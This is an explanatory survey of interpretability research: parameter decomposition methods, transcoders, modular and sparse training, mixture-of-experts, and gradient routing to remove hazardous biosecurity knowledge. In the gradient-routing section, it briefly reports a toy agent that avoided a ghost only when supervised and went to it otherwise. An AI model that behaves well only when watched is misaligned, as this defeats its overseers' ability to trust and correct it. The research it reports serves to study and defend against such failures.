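Braun and colleagues introduced the idea in early 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input they estimated how much every component mattered, kept the k most important, ran the network on those alone, and adjusted the components until the output matched the original. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe three faults in this method, which Braun and Sharkey had themselves helped to develop:

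- Each component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the memory.
- Researchers had to choose k in advance, and even in tiny test networks the method found the right components only for a narrow range of settings.
- The importance estimates came from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in a component. Removing the component is a large change, and gradients often predict its effect badly.

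To save memory, the 2025 paper splits each weight matrix (the table of weights between two sets of numbers) into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A rank-one piece consists of two lists of numbers, V and U. It multiplies the incoming activations by the entries of V and adds up the results to get one number, then multiplies that number by each entry of U to get its outputs. For example, P1 is a rank-one piece. Its V is (2, −1), which turns the inputs into 2v − d, and its U is (1, 0), which sends the result to h1 and nothing to h2. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns contains 589,824 weights, but a rank-one piece of it takes only 1,536 numbers to store.

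A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. One test network maps five input features to two dimensions and then back to five. The method found one piece for each feature in each of these two steps.

The paper replaced the choice of k and the gradients with a number g between 0 and 1 for every piece on every input, called its causal importance. A piece with a g of 1 has to stay, while removing any amount of a piece with a g of 0 should leave the output unchanged. Measuring g directly would take too many trials, so the researchers trained small networks to predict it while also training the pieces. At each training step they multiplied every piece by a random number between its g and 1 and ran the network. They then adjusted the pieces and the small networks to bring the output closer to the original, with a penalty that pushed g towards 0. If g is too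 low for a piece that matters, the random removals soon damage the output.

The stochastic method recovered the known parts of every test network that the attribution-based method had handled, and of some on which that method had failed. But these were all toy networks with a few known mechanisms. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a language model and found that random removals could miss serious failures. A decomposition could do well on average even though removing particular combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces did great damage.

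### Why "in any combination" matters

A simpler requirement would be that the output stays the same when all the unimportant pieces are removed at once, but pieces that cancel each other can meet it. Suppose someone decomposes the brake controller into P1, P2 and two further pieces. P3 adds 5d to the total that enters h1, and P4 subtracts 5d from it. Because P3 and P4 cancel, the four pieces still add up to the original weights. Removing both changes nothing on any input, so they count as unimportant under this requirement.

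At 8 metres and 6 metres per second, removing only P3 lowers the total entering h1 from 4 to 4 − 40 = −36, so h1 becomes 0 and the car doesn't brake. A tester who relied on the joint test would have approved removing P3, even though the brakes depend on it. Removing only P4 raises h1 to 44. The stricter test therefore counts both pieces as important on this input. Training penalizes importance, so it favours decompositions without such pairs.

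Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme case, a set with one component for each training input. Each component reproduces the network's output on its own input and is marked as unimportant on all others. A final component, marked as unimportant on every input, makes the components sum to the original weights. This set passes the joint test perfectly on the training data, although it is only a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the network works. It fails the stricter test because, on any input, the components made for other inputs can stay switched on and spoil the output.

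The lookup table lacks mechanistic faithfulness. A faithful explanation describes the computation the network performs, not just one with the same output. Bushnaq and colleagues give a testable definition for parameter decomposition, which requires every subset of components that includes the important ones to be enough to compute the output. This condition must also hold for explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the whole network.

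### The adversarial method

The 2026 report came out in April from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. Its method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, because an opponent in the training looks for the most damaging combination of removals. The method splits each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where each UVᵀ is a rank-one piece and Δ is whatever the pieces leave over. At every token, each piece gets a multiplier called a mask:

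m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r between 0 and 1

If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.6, anything from 0.6 to 1. Δ always has an importance of 0, so it must be removable everywhere. Multiplying the pieces and Δ by their masks and adding them up gives an altered matrix W′. The reconstruction loss is the divergence between the predictions of the original model and those of the altered one:

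D = sum over all possible next tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the probability the original model gives a token, and q is the probability the altered model gives it. If the two agree, D is 0. If D is 0.83, the altered model typically gives the tokens the original model expects a probability about 2.3 times lower than the original does.

The training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms.

**Stochastic reconstruction** is D with every r drawn at random, as in the 2025 method.

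**Adversarial reconstruction** is D with the r values chosen to make it as large as possible. A search starts from some values, calculates how a small change in each would affect D, and moves them all in the direction that increases D, keeping them between 0 and 1. Each training step runs three rounds of this search and passes the values on to the next step, so the search improves along with the decomposition.

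**Importance minimality** sums g^p over all pieces and averages over tokens, so that few pieces count as important. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A piece with g = 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum at the start and about 0.4 at the end, so the term at first mildly penalizes large values and by the end is close to a count of the pieces in use.

**Frequency minimality** favours simple pieces. A single rank-one piece can sometimes do two unrelated jobs that never occur together, and the minimality term doesn't favour separating them, since one piece is in use either way. The frequency term gives each piece a penalty of s × log₂(1 + s), where s is the sum of its g^p values over a batch of text. If every g is 0 or 1, a piece in use on 8 tokens has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25. Two pieces in use on 4 tokens each have a total penalty of 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 19, so separating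 the jobs lowers the penalty.

**Parameter faithfulness** is the average squared entry of Δ, which keeps the leftover small.

An unlimited opponent would reject good decompositions too. Suppose a thousand of a model's circuits are idle on some input, but because of superposition half of them each add 0.01 to a number and the other half each subtract 0.01. These effects cancel out, but an opponent who removes only the circuits that subtract will shift the number by 5. To stop the search from exploiting such noise when they evaluate a finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues make it use the same r values on every text in a batch. The search should then succeed only through faults that affect many inputs.

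### A four-layer language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on a large public text collection, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They left out the matrix that translates between tokens and activations, which contains more than half of the parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces they provided, 9,972 were still live at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, a token used 205 of these live pieces, about 2%.

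Many pieces have recognizable roles. In the second layer's attention, one responds to the word "it", one to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and one to words about position in time. To test this more systematically, the researchers showed a language model several text samples that activate a piece and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, the pieces scored about as well as the units of ordinary transcoders.

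Most of the attention pieces the researchers examined were spread over several attention heads. Many models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token, and this model has one in its second layer. But the pair of pieces behind this behaviour also acts in other heads of the layer. When the researchers removed one piece of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing other pieces of the same kind had little effect. Someone who tested the model head by head would have attributed to one head a computation that several heads share.

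The reconstruction results depend heavily on the mask. Cross-entropy is the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Bushnaq and colleagues also report how far through its training the original model had the same cross-entropy as the reconstruction. They call this pretraining compute recovered.

| What runs | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
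|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Pieces with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each piece multiplied by its g | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The second row shows that the pieces almost add up to the model, and the later rows show whether a few of them are enough for each token. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after an eighth of its training, so the gap between 2.94 and 2.71 is larger than it looks. The pieces that count as important therefore account for what the model learned early, and much of its later improvement comes from pieces that count as unimportant.

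Random masks, which leave the unimportant pieces partly on, do better than the mask that keeps only the important pieces. One reason is that training never included that second mask. Bushnaq and colleagues left it out on purpose, because training on it gives almost perfect scores without capturing more of the model's computation, just as the lookup table would.

They compare these numbers with an earlier result for GPT-4, where replacing a single layer with a more readable substitute recovered 10% of pretraining compute. The comparison favours their method, since they decomposed every layer. But their model has only 67 million parameters, while GPT-4 is vastly larger, and the comparison assumes that both were trained about equally efficiently.

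The importances come from a transformer that is harder to understand than the language model under study. It has eight layers, and its listed dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model has. Its input is the whole text, including tokens after the one being analyzed. Only the removal tests give a reason to trust its short list of 205 pieces per token.

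### What the opponent found

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition by letting a fresh search choose the masks, with no power over pieces whose g was 1. The longer the search ran, the more damage it did:

| Search steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps the altered model still wrote text that made some sense. After 320 steps its divergence was 40, whereas a model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score below 11. The altered model was therefore confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Removing certain combinations of "unimportant" pieces destroys the model's performance, so the decomposition is not fully faithful by the researchers' own definition.

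They reply that the idle circuits make complete robustness too much to ask, and that robustness to the removals someone might actually carry out would be enough. They admit they don't know how much robustness that is. Noise explains only part of the result, because the search had to use the same mask values on all 128 texts in the batch, a rule meant to keep it from exploiting noise. But it could still adjust tens of thousands of masks, so it may have fitted them to those texts. Testing the most harmful masks on new texts would help settle this.

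Even an imperfect adversary can reveal effects that we miss by removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction, then removed the ones that produce the output of the second layer's attention at the last token. This cut the probability to 0.015 in the original model and to 0.021 in the reduced model with adversarial masks. But when they ran only the important pieces, the same removal left the probability at about 1. That test made the attention layer appear irrelevant to the prediction, even though the original model relies on it.

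A search that used only the joint test also found a set of 14 pieces that predicts the bracket correctly. With adversarial masks on the remaining pieces, the 14 fail completely. A small subnetwork that gives the right answer on its own is therefore weak evidence about how the full model reaches that answer, and the same applies to the masks of Csordás and colleagues.

### Pieces of weights and transcoders

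The main alternative to parameter decomposition is the transcoder, a model trained separately to imitate an MLP block. A transcoder has a different form from the block it replaces, so it can compute the same outputs in a different way. Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into rank-one pieces, and every combination of those pieces is a set of weights that the original network could have had.

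Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once, with either pieces or transcoders, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The pieces degraded its predictions less for any given number of active units, whether the researchers counted units per matrix, units per block or active parameters. But they had trained the pieces to preserve the model's final output, and the transcoders only to copy each layer's activations. When they trained transcoders on the final output too, the pieces were no longer clearly better, though their scores still depended less on whether the test conditions matched the training conditions.

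Transcoders are also prone to feature splitting, where extra units turn one general unit into several narrow ones. When the researchers gave transcoders more units, nearly all of the new ones came into use. When they gave the decomposition between half and four times its usual number of pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This is lower than 9,972 because it counts only pieces that activate at least once in a million tokens.) A tester can therefore hope that the number of parts depends on the model and not on how many pieces the decomposition is given.

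The parts themselves are less stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each piece with its nearest counterpart, the average similarity was about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Some of this variation is harmless, because a mechanism that needs two rank-one pieces can be divided between them in many equally good ways. But a tester who writes a unit test for a particular piece may not find that piece again when the decomposition is rerun.

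### Editing the emoticon mechanism

If a piece does a particular job, changing the piece should change the job. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. In one of these pieces, they kept V, which detects the situation, and replaced U with a direction that raises the probability of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

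For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, small low-rank additions to a weight matrix that are a standard way to modify a model. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on ordinary text. An adapter trained on 10 examples had a better balance of effect and side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons, but a worse one on ordinary text. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both.

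The hand edit did worse than the adapters, but it was the first recipe the researchers tried, and it needed no training. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the example because it looked easy. The two methods weren't independent, because the researchers used the emoticon piece to find the adapters' training examples. The edit is fairly good evidence for the decomposition, since editing a piece with a misleading label would probably not have produced surprised faces. However, it covers only one of the six pieces that respond to emoticons.

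### Decomposing only what matters for some inputs

A full decomposition takes a lot of compute, and a tester may care about only one ability. But running the decomposition only on inputs that use that ability can produce pieces that fail on other inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) explain in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that narrow inputs produce activations in only a few directions, so nothing constrains what the pieces do in the others. In the brake controller, suppose every example has a speed of exactly 6. A piece that computes 12 − d from a fixed offset then works as well as one that computes 2v − d, but it gives the wrong answer at any other speed.

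Their remedy, published in July 2026, is targeted parameter decomposition. They train on target inputs and ordinary text at the same time. On the target inputs, the rank-one pieces must reproduce the model's output however much of Δ an adversary removes. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully on and covers every mechanism the target doesn't use. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of text, so it discourages pieces that interfere with ordinary text.

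In a toy network with 100 known mechanisms, they targeted three inputs and recovered exactly the three mechanisms that process them. This took about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full decomposition. They then targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. This took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces.

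Those pieces can run by themselves. On CSS, the model built from them alone diverged from the original by about 0.6. On other programming languages and on English, the divergence was 2 or more, and the model tended to repeat a single word, such as "the" in English. A tester could therefore run the CSS part of a monolithic model separately, which the subspaces of Saha and colleagues don't allow. But 0.6 is still a noticeable gap, so when the CSS submodel makes a mistake, the full model might not make the same one.

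Removing the CSS part is harder than running it, because many of the 1,638 pieces are also used on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore looked for pieces that were often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such pieces one at a time made the model worse at CSS and left its performance on other languages unchanged.

They also applied the method to a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the token matrices. They targeted two very common lines of Python code, "import numpy as", which people nearly always complete with "np", and "import pandas as", which they complete with "pd". Removing the pieces specific to one line erased that completion and left the model's predictions elsewhere almost unchanged. When they ran the shortcut instead, without ordinary text or a catch-all, removing any of the pieces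 they found badly damaged the model's predictions on other text.

In a stricter test, they swapped the U lists between two pairs of pieces, so that the detector for one line triggered the output of the other, and rescaled them to match. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", in both real code and the bare prompts, and its other predictions hardly changed. The pieces had not been trained to be swapped. The researchers tested only these two pairs, which they had picked in advance as promising, and short memorized phrases are about the easiest targets in a language model.

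A narrow target gives a coarse description, because pieces that always act together on the target can merge into one. The parts a tester gets therefore depend on the inputs used in the decomposition. In the four-layer model, the numpy and pandas lines together use 1,708 pieces of the full decomposition, but the targeted method describes them with 77.

Redundancy is a more serious problem. Suppose the brake controller had two copies of h1, either of which could trigger the brakes on its own. The penalty on importance favours keeping one copy and treating the other as unimportant. A tester who removes the listed copy to check that the car can no longer brake will find that it still can. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model that learns to copy a number in two places, and the targeted method left many of the duplicate pieces in the catch-all. They found preliminary signs of the same failure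 in the CSS decomposition but not in the numpy one. Full decompositions have the same weakness, and nobody has fixed it in either method. This matters most to someone trying to delete a dangerous ability, because the spare copy remains.

### How large a model can be

In July 2026 Vigouroux and Sharkey described the four-layer model as the largest to have been fully decomposed. It has 28 million parameters outside its token matrix, and they estimate that decomposing frontier models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude.

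Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied decomposition to larger models in September by dropping some of the requirements. They train the pieces of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's output, not the model's final output, so the training signal doesn't travel back through dozens of layers. They also tie each piece to a feature in the activations, so that the piece is on when the feature is present and off otherwise. They decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, into 442,368 pieces. They also decomposed one matrix in each of two bigger models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters.

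They ran the adversarial method on the same matrices. In the intruder test, where guessing scores 0.20, it scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen, while their own method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. They also tested the pieces by editing. They chose target features, removed the pieces that influenced them most, and measured how well the change stayed confined to those features, compared with removing random pieces. On Qwen, with a single target feature, their pieces did 6.7 times as well as random ones, and the adversarial method's pieces did 0.9 times as well.

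These runs may understate how well the adversarial method works. Bushnaq and colleagues say that several of its settings usually need tuning for each new model, but Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights on all three models. When they counted active pieces more leniently, the scores on the larger models stayed near chance. A simple variant of a transcoder, which they show can count as a kind of parameter decomposition, scored about the same as their own method in the intruder test on Qwen (0.60 against 0.57), but its edits were less precise.

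Cao and colleagues left out the terms that make the pieces add up to the original weights and let the unimportant pieces be removed in any combination, because these terms had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Their method gives a tester readable pieces of a model with eight billion parameters, but without those terms its training does nothing to rule out a pair like P3 and P4, which looks irrelevant until someone removes only one of them.

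## Can a network be built so that it comes apart cleanly?

Clustering, masking and parameter decomposition are used to look for boundaries inside a finished network. Engineers can also impose boundaries before or during training, so that they know where each part is without a search. The simplest way to do this is Ngo's architectural modularity, which joins separately trained networks. But a boundary in the architecture does not determine what the network learns on either side of it, and restricting training usually makes a network worse at its task.

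### Separate models joined together

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed building whole AI systems this way. He argued that general ability could come from a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating text or drafting an engineering design, so very capable AI need not be a single agent with goals of its own. One service would be developing new services. Structure would come from putting components together, "not partitioning unitary systems".

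The safety argument depends on the boundaries between services. Each service has a task that someone can describe, which a unit test requires. Developers can limit the information and resources that pass between services, and can have separate systems compete and check each other. Drexler accepts that the models inside the services may stay opaque. He also claims that the approach sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality, because real tasks tend to divide into smaller ones.

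This is an argument about how development could go, and Drexler offers no experiment that measures the trade-offs. He also lists many risks, and says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a system of services need further study, which is the old problem of integration testing. The parts are also very large, so a tester who wants to know why a translation service failed still has to examine the inside of a monolithic model.

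### Cutting classifiers into reusable parts

Software engineers wanted modular networks for a different reason, to reuse the parts. Adding or removing a class in an image classifier normally means retraining it. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (2020), Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan split small classifiers into one module per class. Each module decides only whether an image belongs to its class. Pan and Rajan could then combine modules from different networks into a new classifier, or swap one module for another, without retraining. On four datasets of small images, the recombined classifiers were about as accurate as the originals.

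Later work extended the method to convolutional and recurrent networks, then made the splitting part of training. *Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds two penalties named after standard measures of software quality. The cohesion penalty encourages a network to use the same filters for all images of one class, and the coupling penalty discourages sharing filters between classes. The resulting modules were smaller than those cut from a network after ordinary training, but the penalties reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. An image classifier's classes provide a ready list of jobs to divide among modules, but a general-purpose language model has no such list.

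### Few connections between groups

Other penalties act on the wiring without specifying what each part of the network should do. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan and colleagues also tried training methods that promote clustering, which made the weights of plain layered networks more clustered with little loss of accuracy. Other researchers have imitated the brain by giving neurons positions in space and penalizing long connections during training. These networks developed modular wiring, but Béna and Goodman (2025) note in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that both studies they know of needed an additional technique to get it.

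Béna and Goodman, at Imperial College London, tested whether such wiring leads to separate jobs. Their networks have two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each, which run for several time steps. Each neuron connects to every other neuron in its module, but the modules are joined by only a fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction. Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network has to name one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether the digits are both odd or both even, or one of each. Each module could therefore recognize its own digit and send the other module a single bit for whether that digit is odd or even.

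They measure structural modularity by Q, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number to expect if the connections were random. For this design,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

so Q is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and approaches its maximum, 1/2, as the connections disappear. They measure specialization in three ways:

- They train a small separate network to name each digit from one module's activations. A specialized module should reveal its own digit and not the other.
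- They train a readout on both modules together, silence one module, and measure the damage for each digit.
- They hold one digit fixed, vary the other, and check how similar a module's activations stay.

All three measures gave the same result. Even when Q was above 0.4, which means that fewer than about 69 of the 625 connections between the modules were present, the modules were only weakly specialized. Specialization rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum. The task needs just one bit to cross the boundary, but a few dozen connections can carry much more, and nothing in the training discourages the network from using that extra capacity.

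In further experiments, specialization did not appear when the two digits tended to be the same. It was much weaker when both modules received both digits, and then appeared mainly when each module was too small to recognize two digits by itself. In networks with many connections between the modules, specialization fell as soon as the modules began to communicate, so the result of testing a module at one time step might not hold at the next.

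These networks are very small, and Béna and Goodman say that a harder task might lead to more specialization and that Q may not be the best measure of structure. But the task was close to ideal for modules, and *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a mathematical study of simplified networks, reaches a similar conclusion. A modular design guarantees that the modules are combined, but not that each one specializes.

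### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many large language models already have built-in divisions. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP block with many smaller blocks called experts. A small component called the router scores every expert for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process that token. The layer's output is a weighted sum of their outputs. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, each of the 40 layers has 256 experts and uses 8 per token.

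Engineers adopted mixture-of-experts networks to save computation. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that their advantage over dense models keeps growing with scale. This kind of modularity is therefore worth using for efficiency alone, but a tester still needs to know whether each expert has a function that people can describe.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) suggests that experts favour certain topics but don't handle them exclusively. The researchers, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, counted how often the routers of three open models chose each expert on hazardous text and on general text. The experts chosen most often on hazardous text tended to be active on all text. So the researchers subtracted the general count, took the eight experts in each layer with the largest difference, and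 copied them. Before any further training, the copies received 17 to 27% of the routing weight on biosecurity text, compared with the 3 to 6% that an even spread would have given them. Most of the weight still went elsewhere, although some of that went to the original experts, which compete with the copies for the same tokens.

Engineers can give each expert a clear job by assigning it one. Gururangan and colleagues did this in 2021 with DEMix, which gives each domain of text its own expert in every layer. Switching off a domain's experts leaves roughly the model that would have resulted from training without that domain. But the assignment depends on labels, and a large model's training text has few reliable ones.

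### Sending chosen data to chosen weights

Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, *Gradient Routing*, 2024) blocks some of the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights, and which ones it blocks depends on the example. In the brake controller, an engineer could let examples with distant obstacles change only the weights into h2, and examples with near obstacles change only the weights into h1. The controller would still use both units to make its decisions, but anything it learned from distant obstacles would be in h2, so the engineer could remove it by deleting h2.

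Cloud and colleagues tried this on a language model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. They added extra neurons, routed the learning from stories about forests and trees mainly to those neurons, and deleted them after training. When the researchers had labelled every forest story, leaving those stories out of training was the most robust method. When they had labelled only some, routing removed more than leaving out the labelled stories did. DEMix failed unless every story had a label, because the unlabelled forest stories trained the expert that the researchers kept.

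Cloud and colleagues explain this with an effect they call absorption. Once the labelled examples have built useful features in the chosen neurons, the network also uses those features on similar unlabelled examples. The error on those examples is then already small, so training does less to build the same features elsewhere. In another model, they routed only the token "California" to one position in the activations, and tokens such as "Oregon" and "Texas" became associated with that position too.

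The separation was less clean in their largest test. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.7 on hazardous biology text and by 1.9 on ordinary text. The increase was larger on hazardous text only after they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and on two hazardous examples. The loss was then 0.18 higher than before the deletion on hazardous biology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

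*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method. It reserves a few attention heads and neurons for the target topic, and text with the target label can update only these. On some of the text labelled as general, the reserved parts are switched off, which trains the rest of the model to work without them. The remaining text updates the whole model as usual. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology.

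Deleting the reserved parts removed more biology, at any given level of general performance, than leaving biology articles out of training. It even did better than also leaving out medicine, chemistry and the environment. The cost was equivalent to about 5% less training compute. The removal also lasted. To bring the biology back to its original level, the researchers had to fine-tune the model for 350 steps, as many as for the model that had never seen biology or its neighbouring subjects. A model that had learned biology and then gone through RMU needed only 50. (RMU is a standard method that retrains a finished model to scramble its activations on unwanted text.)

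They also measured how much Spanish leaked out of the parts of the network reserved for it. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, and left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so about 0.7% of the information in the unlabelled text had leaked. Smaller models leaked more. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a routing method called GRAM, whose removable modules give the equivalent of many models, each trained with different data left out, from a single training run.

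Gradient routing has also worked on an agent's choices. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond on a five-by-five grid that also contained a ghost. The reward distinguished the two only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were supervised. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid the ghost when supervised and to go to a nearby ghost when not. With routing, supervised episodes updated either a diamond expert or a ghost expert, and the researchers then ran the agent with only the diamond expert. With 5% of squares supervised, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision. This is a toy problem, and the method relies on the remaining expert behaving sensibly by itself, which Cloud and colleagues say does not hold in general.

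### Moving knowledge after training

All of these language models were trained from scratch with routing. Jin and colleagues applied the idea to mixture-of-experts models that were already trained. They added eight copied experts to each layer and continued training, with attention and the other shared parts frozen. Hazardous text could update only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. Two extra penalties pushed the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and general tokens to the old ones. The researchers then deleted the new experts and applied a light version of RMU to what remained.

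The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test of biosecurity knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The last two pairs of columns compare the method with RMU alone, before and after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens.

| Model | Original | New experts kept | New experts deleted | Deleted, then fine-tuned | RMU alone | RMU, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
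| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

For the fine-tuning in the fifth column, the researchers put the new experts back, trained the whole model, and then deleted the experts again. Most of what the model relearned about biosecurity therefore went into the experts and was deleted with them. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so this experiment tests accidental relearning, not whether an attacker could restore the knowledge by training the released model on biology.

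The third and fourth columns compare models that are identical except for the new experts, which makes this a clean ablation. In one Intern-S2 test, deleting eight random old experts per layer barely changed the biosecurity score, which stayed at about 79%. Deleting the eight new ones lowered it to 64%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the knowledge was still in the older parts of the model, and the score fell to 29.6% only after the RMU step.

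### Training with almost every weight at zero

Deleting an expert shows that it held something, but the expert is still a dense block that nobody can read. To get parts small enough to read, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model connects to only a few others, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

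They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed it when they mean-ablated everything else. A circuit consists of nodes, which are neurons or single channels that a layer reads or writes, and edges, which are individual nonzero weights. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same overall loss. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

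The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The components involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 this circuit uses.

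Another circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues reasoned that the average should shrink as the text gets longer, so the model should fail to close long nested lists properly. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment caused the opposite error, making the model produce two closing brackets where one was correct. Studying the circuit therefore predicted errors of the whole network on inputs that were not in the original task.

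These are favourable cases. The researchers picked three circuits to explain by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, unlike in dense models.

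Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, and they do not expect the method ever to produce frontier models. They also found it harder to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists both problems.

### Paying for boundaries

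The results above differ widely on how much imposed modularity makes models worse, which is the standard objection to it. Mixture-of-experts layers save compute, reserving a region for biology takes about 5% more, and restricting every connection takes at least a hundred times as much. The compute required seems to rise with how much a tester can learn from the parts. A tester can switch off a reserved region to check whether a model can do without some knowledge. Unlike the bracket circuit, though, a reserved region doesn't show how the knowledge works.

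OpenAI's researchers partly get around the extra compute that sparse models need by using a sparse model to study a dense one. They train the two together, with small translators called bridges that convert activations from one to the other at every layer. In one test they changed the channel for quotation marks in the sparse model and passed the change through a bridge, and the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on predicting a colon, worked less well. To save compute, they suggest training such a sparse model only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal, though it would then reveal little about other inputs.

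Some damage to other abilities may be unavoidable. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, so removing one may damage the other however well the method works. In Jin and colleagues' Qwen model, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. (Their headline figure of less than three points compares the model with and without the new experts, so it leaves out the accuracy already lost in the relocation.) They reply that most of the damage is in related subjects. In the biosecurity experiments, ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the exam and account for 57 to 75% of the drop. That loss matters less for a coding assistant than for a hospital. Less closely related abilities also suffered. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma cut its score on school mathematics problems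 from 71.4% to 53.6%, although fine-tuning restored nearly all of it.

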